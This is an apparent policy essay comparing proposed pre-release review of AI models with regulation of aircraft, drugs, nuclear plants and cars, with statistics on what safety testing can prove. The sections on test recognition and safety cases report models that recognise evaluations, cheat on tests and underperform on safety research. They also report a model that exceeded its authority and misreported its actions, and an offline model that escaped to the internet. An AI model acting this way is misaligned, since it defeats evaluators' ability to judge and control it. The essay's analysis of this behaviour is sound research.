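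### Nuclear power

Nuclear power is the strongest example against heavy regulation. Charles Komanoff calculated in *Power Plant Cost Escalation* (1981) that American reactors finished in 1978 cost 142 percent more to build, per unit of capacity and after inflation, than those finished in 1971. This increase came before the accident at Three Mile Island. Coal plants became 68 percent more expensive over the same period, partly because of new pollution controls, so some of the increase in reactor costs was not specific to nuclear power.

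Komanoff attributed most of the rise to new safety requirements. Regulators often imposed these during construction, so utilities had to redesign or replace work they had already paid for. Delays also added interest, and rates were high in the 1970s. If a utility had borrowed $2 billion at 10 percent for a nearly finished plant, each further year of work would add $200 million in interest on top of construction costs.

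Later research found a wider range of causes. Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues (2020), in *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction*, broke down the costs of American plants item by item. More than half of the increase between 1976 and 1987 came from indirect costs, such as engineering and supervision. The cost of the containment building, which keeps radiation in after an accident, more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, only partly because of safety rules. Regulation may still have contributed to the indirect costs, since a rule that requires more inspections also requires more supervisors.

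Americans' use of electricity also grew much more slowly after the 1973 oil crisis, and utilities found that they had ordered too many plants of every kind. They cancelled all the reactors they had ordered between 1975 and 1978, and ordered no more for three decades.

France and South Korea built reactors in large numbers without such an extreme rise in cost. The French state utility built 58 reactors to a few standard designs. Lina Escobar Rangel and François Lévêque (2015) found in *Revisiting the Cost Escalation Curse of Nuclear Power* that costs fell when the utility repeated a design and rose when it moved to a larger one. Jessica Lovering and colleagues (2016) found that South Korea's costs fell by about half between the first reactors of the 1970s and those of the 2000s. Their study, *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors*, leaves out interest, and critics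 said this omission hides the cost of delays.

Neither France nor South Korea is a clean test of regulation. France did not have a fully independent nuclear regulator until 2006, so lighter oversight may have kept its costs down. In 2012 and 2013, South Korean investigators found that suppliers had forged safety certificates for thousands of reactor parts, which suggests that some of the savings came from poor checking. France has also lost its advantage. Its newest reactor, at Flamanville, started up 12 years late and cost about four times the original estimate of €3.3 billion.

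The most recent American reactors, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, used a standard design that the regulator approved in advance to prevent expensive changes during construction. The two reactors still finished about seven years late and cost more than $30 billion, over twice the original estimate, because the builders had little recent experience and started before they had finished the detailed drawings.

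Dourado adds that nuclear regulation has no equivalent of the safety continuum. A training reactor at Texas A&M University produces 5 watts of heat, about as much as a hand-warmer, but needs a licence under the same framework as a power plant. With few small reactors to practise on, new companies struggle to find engineers who have built a reactor.

Together, the studies suggest that regulation caused a substantial part of the American cost increase, mainly because the requirements kept changing during construction. They do not show that strict but stable rules would have had the same effect.

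### Cars

American car manufacturers do not need government approval before selling a new model. Under a 1966 law, the government sets safety standards for things like brakes and seat belts, and each manufacturer certifies that its own cars comply. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration buys and tests some of these cars. If a manufacturer finds a safety defect, it has five working days to tell the agency and must then repair the cars for free. The agency can also order a recall.

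Deaths per 100 million miles driven on US roads fell from 5.5 in 1966 to 1.26 in 2023, while the distance driven more than tripled. But the rate had already fallen from about 24 in 1921 to 5.5 before there were any federal standards. Better roads and medical care, older and more experienced drivers, and stricter drink-driving laws all helped. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration estimated in 2015 that vehicle safety technology had saved more than 600,000 lives since 1960, over half of them through seat belts. The estimate includes equipment that manufacturers introduced before a standard required it.

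In the European Union, a national authority has to approve each type of car before it goes on sale. Europeans still buy millions of cars a year. Requiring approval in advance can therefore work for a mass-market product, although cars change less between models than AI does.

The weakness of self-certification is that the regulator relies on the manufacturer to report defects. General Motors engineers knew in the early 2000s that some ignition switches could slip out of position while the car was moving, which cut the engine and disabled the airbags. The company did not recall the cars until 2014, and its own compensation fund linked the fault to 124 deaths. Even after a recall, cars go unrepaired if their owners ignore the notice. An AI developer that ran every copy of a model on its own computers could repair it much more quickly.

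### What the growing industries had in common

Sales of airliners, drugs and cars all grew under strict rules. Their manufacturers could spread the cost of meeting the rules over many copies. Boeing pays for one type certificate and sells hundreds of aircraft, and a drug company sells millions of pills after one approval. American utilities mostly built each reactor as a separate project, which made the cost harder to spread. AI developers are well placed to spread it, because copying a model costs almost nothing. For a model with a billion users, a $20 million review would cost 2 cents per user.

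The companies also knew the requirements before they spent most of their money. The FAA normally judges a new design by the rules in force when the manufacturer applies, whereas utilities building reactors in the 1970s had to meet new rules during construction. This will be difficult to copy for AI because models change so quickly that regulators will need to revise their tests often. A developer that had to meet a new requirement in the middle of a training run would be in the same position as those utilities. One solution is to fix the tests for each model when training starts and apply any new ones to the next model, unless there is an urgent danger.

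Regulators also left room for small projects to experiment. Amateur aircraft and early drug trials expose few people to harm, so regulators can allow more risk. Exemptions for small AI models serve the same purpose, provided that the exempt models are less dangerous.

Finally, governments paid for things the industries needed, such as beacons, airmail, roads and medical research. This support makes the historical comparison less useful to supporters of regulation, since a government that only restricted AI companies would not be copying the policy under which aviation grew. Testing AI systems with classified information about weapons or cyberattacks might be a modern equivalent of the beacons, because companies could not do it alone.

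### How much delay AI could absorb

Speed is the largest difference between AI and the older industries. METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that the model completes half the time. METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimate that time horizons on mostly software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. If a review takes *t* months, the horizon of the newest models grows in the meantime by a factor of:

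2^(*t* ÷ 3.6)

| Length of review | Doublings | Growth in time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days, as in the American AI Security Act | 0.27 | 1.2 times |
| 60 days, with the bill's extension | 0.55 | 1.5 times |
| 6 months, as for a priority drug | 1.7 | 3.2 times |
| 10 months, as for a standard drug | 2.8 | 6.9 times |
| 5 years, as for a quick airliner certification | 17 | About 100,000 times |

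METR found that the best public models can manage tasks of up to 27 hours. With a 30-day delay, the best available to the public would manage about 22 hours, and most users would hardly notice. A five-year certification would make no sense, because the model would be long obsolete by the time it was approved.

The doubling time seems fairly reliable as a description of METR's tests. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. The horizons themselves could be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3.

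Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from data published by OpenAI and Google that real tasks are messier than the tests and that AI handles much shorter ones than the trend implies. At OpenAI, the length of tasks that AI completed with 80 percent success grew much more slowly between June and October than forecasts based on METR's trend had predicted. If task length actually doubled every year, it would grow only 6 percent during a 30-day review, but a five-year review would still leave the public with models a thirtieth as capable as the newest ones by this measure.

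If a review delayed every model by 30 days, users would get each improvement a month late, but improvements would come as fast as before. Progress would slow only if the review stopped a company from training its next model or cost it enough revenue to reduce its research. The training authorisation in *Certified Safe* could slow progress in this way, but a review just before release mostly would not.

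Longer reviews would widen the gap between the models developers can use and those the public can use. If developers could use their models internally during a ten-month review, their staff would have models with about seven times the time horizon of those on sale. A company could use this advantage to compete in other industries, or a government could demand access that the public lacked. ChinaTalk estimates that American developers lead Chinese ones by six to seven months, so a ten-month review could also mean that American customers get newer models from China than from American companies.

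If the agency falls behind, a review can take longer than the time written into the law. Suppose that the agency can review ten models a year and developers submit twelve. After three years, six models would be waiting, and a new applicant would wait about seven months for its review to begin. The NSA's deadline would prevent such a queue, but only by leaving some models unexamined. Charging developers for reviews, as the drug regulator does, would let the agency hire more staff as the number of models grew.

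## Whether an AI model can be tested to an aircraft standard

Reviewing a model before release is worth the delay only if the review can distinguish dangerous models from safe ones. The FAA can do this reasonably well for aircraft because engineers understand the physics and can study an aircraft's parts separately, the aircraft flies within set limits, and its design stays the same after testing. A frontier model mostly lacks these properties, though its design does stay partly the same after testing.

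### What makes an aircraft testable

Engineers know the equations for how metal bends and air flows, so they can draw conclusions about conditions they did not test. If a wing holds one and a half times the greatest expected load, it will also hold any smaller load. *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) points out that software lacks this continuity. A program fails on particular combinations of inputs, not when some stress gets too high, so testing it under extra stress does not create a safety margin. Language models have the same weakness. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) cites research in which models that responded safely to one wording of a request did not reliably do so when the same request was worded differently.

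An aircraft also has a maximum speed, altitude and weight, and the manufacturer tests it up to those limits. A model accepts any text. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, the number of possible 100-word prompts is:

10,000¹⁰⁰ = 10⁴⁰⁰

Nearly all of these are nonsense, but the sensible ones are still far too many to try.

A manufacturer can run a hydraulic pump on a bench for thousands of hours and then work out what its failure would do to the aircraft. A model consists of billions of numbers that training adjusts together, and nobody can take out the ones responsible for chemistry and test them alone. The coverage tests in DO-178C, the aircraft software standard, measure how much of a program's code has been run. A developer could quickly reach full coverage and learn very little, because almost any prompt runs most of the code that operates a model, and the model's behaviour depends on the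 numbers. The equipment around a model, such as filters, access controls and logs, is more like an aircraft part, and engineers can test it separately.

A model is easier to test than an aircraft in one respect, because copies of the same model are identical, whereas two aircraft of the same type differ slightly. But customers can change a model's instructions after the test or, as Stoica points out, connect it to new tools.

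### Why drug-style approval fits AI poorly

In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) examine whether AI would suit the kind of approval used for drugs. They argue that drug approval works because of conditions that took most of a century to develop. The regulator can identify the product, which is a molecule, and the company responsible for it. Doctors know which harms to look for, such as liver damage, and how to measure them. The regulator can see when a company runs a trial. Unapproved drugs are also hard to sell on a large scale, partly because insurers pay only for recognised treatments.

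The product is much harder to define for AI, because developers and customers keep changing models after release. Researchers can combine results from thousands of patients who take the same drug, but they may learn little about the next version of an AI model from testing the current one.

Carpenter and Ezell's deeper objection is that nobody can put probabilities on many of the harms. The economist Frank Knight distinguished this kind of uncertainty from ordinary risk in 1921. People rolling a die know the possible results and the odds, but with AI they may be able to list some possible disasters without knowing the odds, and there may be others nobody has thought of. Tests tend to cover scenarios people have already imagined. Before the 2008 financial crisis, regulators ran stress tests on the American mortgage giants, but the tests did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

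A regulator would also need to check that developers had done the tests properly. Carpenter and Ezell compare AI developers with American banks, which report hundreds of figures every quarter and answer to government agencies with more than 60,000 examiners. Even the drug regulator struggles to make companies finish their research. Companies promised 85 follow-up studies of drugs approved in 2008 and had completed 26 of them five years later.

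Carpenter and Ezell do not conclude that approval is impossible for AI. They think it could become workable if several things happened:

- Governments began with lighter rules and learned from them. American drug law started in 1906 with the power to remove products after sale, and the power to block them came later.
- Researchers agreed on standard tests and on measurements that predict serious harm.
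- A small number of large companies continued to dominate the industry, so that regulators could keep track of them.
- Data centres reported very large training runs, so that a company could not easily hide one.
- Countries adopted similar minimum rules.

The state laws and the EU's AI Act have since provided some of the lighter rules, but the measurements are a harder problem. Cancer researchers can treat a shrinking tumour as an early sign that a drug will prolong life, because they can later check how long the patients lived. An AI regulator might treat a high score on a biology test as an early sign of danger, but it has no past AI catastrophes to check this against. Carpenter and Ezell also admit that learning by experience would not work if the first disaster were irreversible.

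### What a clean test can prove

Suppose that testers run a model *n* times and see no failures. If the true failure rate is *p* per run and the runs are independent, the probability of this result is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper limit on *p* is the rate at which a clean result would have only a 5 percent chance of occurring:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

Under the statistical rule of three, engineers would need three billion hours without a failure to show by testing alone that an aircraft system fails less than once in a billion hours. That would take 1,000 aircraft flying nonstop about 340 years.

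*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), by the NASA engineers Butler and Finelli, made a similar calculation for a target ten times stricter. It found that even with 10,000 copies of a system on test, the first failure would take an average of 114 years to appear. Fixing errors during testing did not help enough. In one program they studied, the failure rate fell quickly as programmers removed the first few errors, but the later errors appeared so rarely that finding the last one that needed fixing would have taken about 340,000 years.

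Littlewood and Strigini reached the same conclusion by a different method. They considered an observer who knows nothing about a program except that it has run for *t*₀ hours without failing. The probability that it will run for another *t* hours without failing is then:

*t*₀ ÷ (*t*₀ + *t*)

A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has an even chance of running another 1,000, but only about a one in a million chance of reaching a billion. A good record with earlier products adds less confidence than one might expect. If a company's last ten products all met the standard, and nothing else is known, the estimated chance that the next one will too is 11 in 12.

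No one has ever shown by testing that aircraft software meets the one-in-a-billion target. Aviation relies instead on careful development, backup systems and experience in service. It would be unreasonable to demand that AI developers prove by testing what Boeing cannot prove about its own software, but Boeing has other evidence that AI developers mostly lack.

AI models do have an advantage, since a developer can run thousands of copies at once. Suppose that a model completes 100,000 test runs without a serious failure. The upper limit on its failure rate is 3 in 100,000. If customers then run it ten million times a day, the number of failures could be as high as:

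(3 ÷ 100,000) × 10,000,000 = 300 a day

The true number might be zero, but the test cannot rule out 300 failures a day. To lower the limit to one a day, the developer would need 30 million clean runs. A large company could afford the computing, but someone must also judge the results. If a person took ten minutes to check each run, the checking would take five million hours. Developers therefore use other AI models as judges. Missing a random tenth of failures would raise the limit only slightly, but if the judge missed every failure of one type, the test would set no limit on how often that type occurs.

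Kaur uses the same statistics to work out which claims a safety test can support. A widely used set of 520 harmful prompts is large enough to show that a model gives harmful answers to fewer than 1 percent of such prompts, but it is almost useless for rarer failures. If someone thinks a model is equally likely to fail once in 1,000 prompts or once in 2,000, 520 harmless answers should lower their probability for the worse rate only from 50 percent to about 44 percent. Kaur compared eight sets of tests with this standard and found them adequate for common harms, but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

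Skilled testers can do much better than a fixed list of prompts. In an example of Kaur's, a team of experts would get a dangerous answer from 90 percent of unsafe models and only 10 percent of safe ones. If one attempt produced no dangerous answer, the odds that the model was unsafe would fall ninefold. The fixed list would need about 4,400 prompts to provide as much evidence about a failure that occurs once in 1,000 prompts. This favours bills such as the American AI Security Act, under which experts would look for a few specific abilities. But Kaur made up the 90 and 10 percent as an illustration, and to measure the real figures a team would have to practise on models already known to be dangerous or safe.

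Two other methods get more information from each test:

- Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, limit the chance that the next run will reveal a new type of failure. They build on a statistical method for estimating how many animal species remain unseen, which counts the species that have turned up only once. If 10,000 runs include 12 types of failure that each occurred once, the chance that the next run will bring a new type is about 12 in 10,000. Their version stays valid if the developer checks the results repeatedly and stops when they look good enough, which would invalidate an ordinary calculation.
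- Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measure how likely each prompt is to produce a dangerous answer, even if it usually does not. The highest of these probabilities rises predictably as testers try more prompts. Jones and colleagues used this trend to forecast failures at up to 1,000 times as many prompts as they had tested.

With a thousandfold extension, a developer could use 100,000 test prompts to forecast what might happen over 100 million, or ten days of use in the example above. Both methods work best when the test prompts resemble what customers will ask. Li and colleagues' method can correct for a difference between test prompts and customer prompts, but only if the developer knows what the difference is.

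### Shared failures and deliberate attacks

The rule of three applies only if the runs are independent. Many AI tests are variations on the same task, so 100,000 runs may provide far less evidence than 100,000 independent ones would. If they consist of 1,000 tasks with 100 nearly identical versions of each, and the model either passes or fails all the versions of a task, the developer has done only 1,000 tests. The upper limit on the failure rate then rises from 3 in 100,000 to 3 in 1,000, which raises the number of possible failures a day from 300 to 30,000.

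Copies of a model also share its mistakes after release. If a certain kind of web page makes one copy leak a password, it will probably make the others do the same, whereas a worn pump on one aircraft does not mean that every other pump is about to fail. A company that uses a thousand copies to check each other's work may therefore get the same wrong answer from all of them.

Using different models should help, but probably less than one would hope. In the 1970s and 1980s, software engineers tried the same idea by having separate teams write programs for the same job and letting the programs vote. If three programs each fail once in a million runs and their failures are independent, two of them will fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption of independence by running 27 separately written programs on a million inputs. Butler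 and Finelli report that the programs failed together much more often than independence would predict. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others, so an input that makes one team's program fail is more likely to make another's fail. AI companies train their models on much of the same text and with similar methods, so their models may well share weaknesses too.

Attackers are an even bigger problem for the statistics. Suppose only one prompt in ten million gets past a model's safeguards. A random test of 100,000 prompts has a 1 percent chance of including one. But an attacker does not choose prompts at random. Once someone finds wording that works, they can reuse it and post it online, and the failure rate among attackers could rise from nearly zero to nearly 100 percent in a day. Singh (2026), in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under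 Adaptive Adversaries*, proves more generally that no finite test can rule out an attacker who waits until the system is certified before interfering with it.

The FAA avoids much of this problem because its failure-rate targets exclude sabotage, which other authorities handle through airport security. An AI regulator could similarly test what a model can do with its safeguards removed, and then decide separately who may use it.

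### Models that recognise tests

An AI model may behave differently when it is being tested, which an aircraft does not. The closest example from an older industry is Volkswagen, which sold diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests and reduced emissions only during those tests. Researchers exposed the difference by measuring the exhaust on ordinary roads. Volkswagen's engineers programmed the cars to cheat, but AI models can learn to recognise a test without anyone intending it.

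OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a newsletter post by thezvi that quotes the company's safety report. Researchers used to rely on a model's written reasoning to find out whether it had noticed a test, but this is getting less reliable. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'* reports that, in OpenAI's tests, GPT-6 Astra followed instructions to change its written reasoning in 60.9 percent of cases, compared with 16.1 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6 Astra also sometimes wrote less reasoning after learning that someone was monitoring it.

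Models also cheat on tests by breaking the rules to reach the goal. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, looked for cheating in its cybersecurity tests without prompting any model to cheat. All five models it tested cheated, and when asked afterwards, they called it wrong less than half the time, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. The institute treats its figures as minimums because its automated monitor may have missed cases.

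Cheating on a test can make a model look more capable than it is. The US standards agency, NIST, found cases in which agents solved a task by obtaining information they would not have had in the real situation. A regulator might then restrict a model for an ability it does not have. A model that did worse than it could would be more dangerous, because the regulator might underestimate its abilities and approve it.

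OpenAI reported a case of such underperformance in November. Its researchers prepared pairs of programming tasks that differed only in their names, comments and documents, so that one task looked like safety research and the other like work on making AI more capable. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, GPT-6 Astra completed 10 percent of the graded items in the safety version and 16 percent in the other. Open refusals explained little of the gap, but it almost disappeared when the researchers excluded every run in which the model's reasoning expressed an ethical concern.

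OpenAI found no evidence that the model was trying to hide its abilities or influence decisions about its release, and thinks excessive caution is the simplest explanation. But thezvi reports in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* that the company's monitors did not flag most of the cases staff had noticed. The motive matters less to a regulator than the effect, because if the comments in a file can change a score by more than a third, a low score on a test that looks like a weapons test is weak evidence that the model lacks the ability.

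Tests can give a regulator good grounds for blocking a model, even though passing them does not prove that a model is safe. In September, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because its own tests showed that the model sometimes exceeded its authority and misreported what it had done. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* also describes UK tests of GPT-6 Astra, which completed a simulated attack on other organisations' software in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute that ran the tests acknowledged that the model may have acted differently because it recognised the simulation, but the model had still failed to follow instructions.

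Watching a model in real use, as Stoica proposes, partly solves the problem of recognition. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that staff trying out a model designed for long tasks found new kinds of failure that earlier tests had missed. The company paused access, wrote new tests based on the failures and added monitoring before restoring limited access.

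A regulator could require a gradual release for the same reason. In the earlier example, if 1 percent of customers got the model first, they would run it 100,000 times a day. After 30 days without a serious failure, the upper limit on the failure rate would be one in a million runs, or up to ten failures a day once everyone had access. But a gradual release exposes people to the risk, and an attacker could wait for the full release.

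### Safety cases

Since no single test is enough, a developer would have to combine several kinds of evidence. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by such evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) traces the idea to industries such as energy and petrochemicals, where safety had mostly meant following design rules. After a series of accidents between the 1960s and 1980s, critics argued that a company could follow every rule without considering whether its plant was safe as a whole.

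One of the worst of these accidents happened in the offshore oil industry. In July 1988, workers on the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea started a pump without knowing that another shift had removed its safety valve for maintenance. The resulting leak caused explosions and a fire that killed 167 people. A public inquiry recommended safety cases, and Britain made them compulsory offshore in 1992. In a safety case, the operator must identify what could cause a major accident and explain how it controls each hazard. The regulator must accept the case before the operator can run the platform.

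British nuclear operators must also maintain safety cases for their plants. A safety case can make software easier to test by relying on it less. Suppose a reactor needs an emergency shutdown once a year, and the shutdown may fail no more than once in 10,000 years. If one computer did the whole job, engineers would need to run about 30,000 simulated emergencies without a failure to show it was reliable enough. If the computer had a simple mechanical backup that failed once in 100 emergencies, the computer could also fail once in 100, and engineers could show that with only about 300 failure-free tests. The two systems must not share a cause of failure, so engineers use different technologies for them.

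For an AI model, a safety case about biological weapons might run as follows:

- Scope: customers can use the model online but cannot download it. The case expires after six months, or earlier if the developer retrains the model or gives it new tools.
- Objective: the model does not make it materially easier for a beginner to produce a dangerous pathogen.
- Argument: producing one involves at least one step that beginners cannot manage alone, and the model cannot get them through it.
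- Evidence: specialists identified the difficult step. Testers removed the model's safeguards, trained it on examples from experts and still could not get useful help with that step. In a trial, 40 beginners used the model and none completed it.

Writing the argument out makes its weak points easier to find. The specialists may have missed an easier method. By the rule of three, a trial in which all 40 beginners failed is still consistent with a success rate of up to about 7 percent. The model might also have underperformed because it recognised the test. Training it on expert examples should reduce that risk, since a model that kept giving poor answers would be penalised during training. But nobody can be sure this brings out its full ability.

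Buhl and colleagues call this an inability argument, and developers can no longer make it for some of the most capable models. OpenAI rates GPT-6.2 Astra as High for biological and chemical capabilities and Critical, its top level, for cybersecurity. The developer of such a model has to argue instead that its safeguards are strong enough or that the model will not misuse its abilities.

Suppose that a filter misses one dangerous request in 100 and that a separate system for monitoring accounts also misses one in 100. If the two are independent, one request in 10,000 gets past both. If a tenth of the requests that fool the filter also fool the monitor, the figure is one in 1,000. With 100 serious attempts a year, someone would succeed about once every ten years. In their sketch of a safety case, Buhl and colleagues set the limit for an event that kills at least 1,000 people at one in ten million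 a year. To meet it, the chance that a successful attempt would lead to such an event would have to be below:

10⁻⁷ ÷ 0.1 = 10⁻⁶, or one in a million

Nobody has evidence for a figure like that. The regulator could accept a higher risk or use the calculation mainly to find the safeguard that most needs improvement. In this example, a developer would gain more from preventing shared failures than from slightly improving the filter.

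The case for an AI agent could also depend on a simple barrier outside the model, like the mechanical system that backs up the reactor's computer. A developer might keep the agent off the internet so that a mistake in its reasoning could not harm anyone else. But such a barrier can fail, as it did on 20 September, when an OpenAI model in training that was supposed to be offline used a weakness in the system that looks up internet addresses to reach a public chatbot. Monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes, but OpenAI did not stop the run for about two and a half hours, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*.

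Critics say safety cases can create false confidence, because a weak argument can look thorough and few reviewers have the time or knowledge to find its flaws. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little evidence on how well safety cases prevent accidents, although most people who work with them consider them effective. They also accept that nobody yet knows how to write an adequate safety case for much more dangerous models. For now, a safety case organises the evidence about an AI model better than a list of test scores does, but it cannot make up for missing evidence.

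### Looking inside the model

Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it produces an answer, might supply some of the missing evidence. Researchers can look for patterns in a model's internal activity that accompany lying or recognising a test, much as an aircraft mechanic can use ultrasound to find a crack before the part breaks. They could then suppress the pattern for recognising a test, repeat the test and see whether the model behaves worse. This would address the biggest weakness in the inability argument, that the model may be hiding what it can do.

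OpenAI is investigating this kind of monitoring as an alternative to reading a model's written reasoning. It is not yet comparable to inspecting an aircraft part. Mechanics know what a sound part looks like and where cracks tend to form, whereas researchers understand only some of the patterns inside a large model. Finding a pattern for deception gives them good reason to investigate, but finding none does not show that the model is honest, because it may deceive people in a way they do not know how to detect.

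Researchers also have to test the detector, and the same statistical limit applies. A detector that catches all of 1,000 known lies could still miss three in 1,000 lies of the same kind. Most of the known lies would also come from models that researchers had instructed or trained to lie, and a model that learned to deceive on its own might have a different pattern.

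## Whether the inspectors can be competent, independent and fair

How well even a good test works depends on who runs it and what they know. The FAA had decades of experience, detailed rules and thousands of staff, yet it approved the Boeing 737 MAX, two of which crashed in less than five months, killing 346 people. An AI regulator would start with much less of all three. It might also come to favour the companies it oversees, or use its power to punish them.

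### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing launched the 737 MAX in 2011 to compete with a more fuel-efficient Airbus. The MAX had larger engines than older 737s, and Boeing had to mount them higher and further forward to fit them under the low wings. In some steep manoeuvres, this made the nose rise too easily. To correct this, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down without any action by the pilot.

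The first version of MCAS worked only at high speed. It needed signals from two kinds of sensor and could move the tail by at most 0.6 degrees at a time. In 2016 Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds, raised the limit to 2.5 degrees and dropped one kind of sensor. A single vane on the side of the nose, which measures the angle of the oncoming air, could now trigger the system. If the vane was faulty, MCAS would push the nose down, and do so again seconds after the pilot corrected it.

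Boeing rated an unwanted activation in normal flight as "major", two levels below "catastrophic". A catastrophic rating would have barred Boeing from relying on one vane, because FAA rules don't allow a single failure to have catastrophic results. Boeing assumed pilots would recognise and correct the problem within seconds. But House Transportation Committee investigators found that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator in 2012, and had judged the result catastrophic. The NTSB found that Boeing had not simulated the other alarms a faulty vane would set off.

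In March 2016 Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 MAX asked the FAA to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The officials responsible for training agreed because they thought it activated only in rare high-speed conditions. The pilot learned that November that MCAS would activate in a wider range of conditions and told a colleague that he had unknowingly lied to the regulators, but did not correct the mistake. A jury acquitted him of fraud in 2022. Boeing had a financial reason to keep training short, since it had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million per aircraft if pilots needed simulator sessions. According to the Transportation Department's inspector general, FAA test pilots knew about the change to MCAS, but key certification engineers did not, because Boeing had not submitted documents describing it.

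The FAA had also delegated more of the work to Boeing's in-house unit over time, from 28 of 87 certification plans at first to 79 of 91 by November 2016. About 45 FAA employees oversaw roughly 1,500 members of the unit. In a Boeing survey that year, 39 percent of the members who answered reported undue pressure.

On 29 October 2018, a miscalibrated sensor on Lion Air Flight 610 triggered MCAS, Boeing software that pushes the nose down, more than 20 times before the plane crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. Nine days later the FAA issued an emergency directive that reminded pilots how to stop unwanted movements of the tail but did not mention MCAS. In December, FAA staff estimated that without a fix the fault could cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's life, or one every two or three years. The agency let the MAX keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software.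 On 10 March 2019, MCAS pushed down the nose of Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, and 157 people died. The pilots had switched off the tail's electric motor, as the directive advised, but could not move the tail back by hand at that speed.

China grounded the MAX the next day and the United States followed on 13 March. The FAA let it fly again in November 2020, after Boeing had made MCAS compare both vanes, act only once per event and leave the pilot enough control to overcome it. In December, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The act requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about any system that can move the flight controls without a pilot's command, and it requires the FAA to check a company's assumptions about how pilots will react before delegating findings on critical new features.

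The FAA renewed Boeing's delegated authority for three years in 2025. It also let Boeing resume issuing airworthiness certificates for some new MAXs, a job the FAA had taken over in 2019. Despite the reforms, an expert panel set up under the 2020 law found in 2024 that Boeing could still retaliate against members of the unit, for example through their pay.

The 737 MAX case mainly shows that the FAA failed to oversee the work it delegated to Boeing. The FAA had delegated most certification work for decades while flying became safer, and its own engineers would probably have missed the danger too if they had read the same incomplete documents. After the Lion Air crash, the FAA itself decided to let the MAX keep flying. But delegation made the failure more likely, because the people who knew about a pilot's slow reaction in the simulator worked for Boeing, and the FAA had fewer staff who understood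 the system.

An AI evaluator would depend on the developer in the same way. Anthropic's framework would entitle the evaluator to reasonable answers to relevant questions, but an evaluator who didn't know that the developer had loosened a filter after the tests wouldn't think to ask about it. The American AI Security Act would require a new review after a "substantial modification", but the developer would usually judge first whether a change was substantial. A stricter rule would require developers to report any change that undermines an earlier safety finding, however small the change looks.

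### Who chooses the evaluator

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator serves the firms it oversees rather than the public. The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries tend to get the regulation they want, because each firm has a lot at stake and each member of the public has little. Capture can happen without bribes, since an evaluator that wants its contract renewed has a reason to be lenient.

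Anthropic calls one version of this problem "evaluator shopping", in which a developer looks for the evaluator that will ask the least of it. Suppose that five evaluators are available, and each has a 20 percent chance of wrongly clearing a particular dangerous model. If a regulator assigns one at random, the chance of a wrong clearance is 20 percent. If the developer can sound out all five in private and hire the most favourable, and their errors are independent, it is:

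1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67 percent

The true figure would be lower if the evaluators tended to make the same mistakes. But over time, shopping for lenient evaluators would also put the strict ones out of business.

September's Joint Commitment does little to prevent this, because it does not specify who chooses the auditors or what standards they apply, according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026). CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies have since agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December. Developers can also limit evaluators' access or stop using them, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026).

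Anthropic's framework suggests four remedies: licensing evaluators, rating them, assigning the best-rated ones to developers at random, and paying them from a common fund. A field experiment in India supports several of these. Industrial plants in Gujarat used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Esther Duflo and colleagues assigned auditors to some plants at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and had others repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant met the limit, and the plants then polluted less. The experiment tested the changes together, so it does not show how much each one helped.

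Assigning inspectors at random is the most direct way to keep developers from shopping for a lenient one, but it needs a large enough pool. If only three organisations are qualified, and only one of them knows much about biological weapons, there is little to randomise. Anthropic suggests using random assignment particularly in high-stakes cases, where specialists are also scarcest.

A common fund prevents any one developer from threatening to withhold an evaluator's fee. If the industry controls the fund, developers could still agree to cut the total, so it would be safer for Congress to set their contributions by law. Licensing would exclude incompetent evaluators, but the licensed ones could still compete by being lenient.

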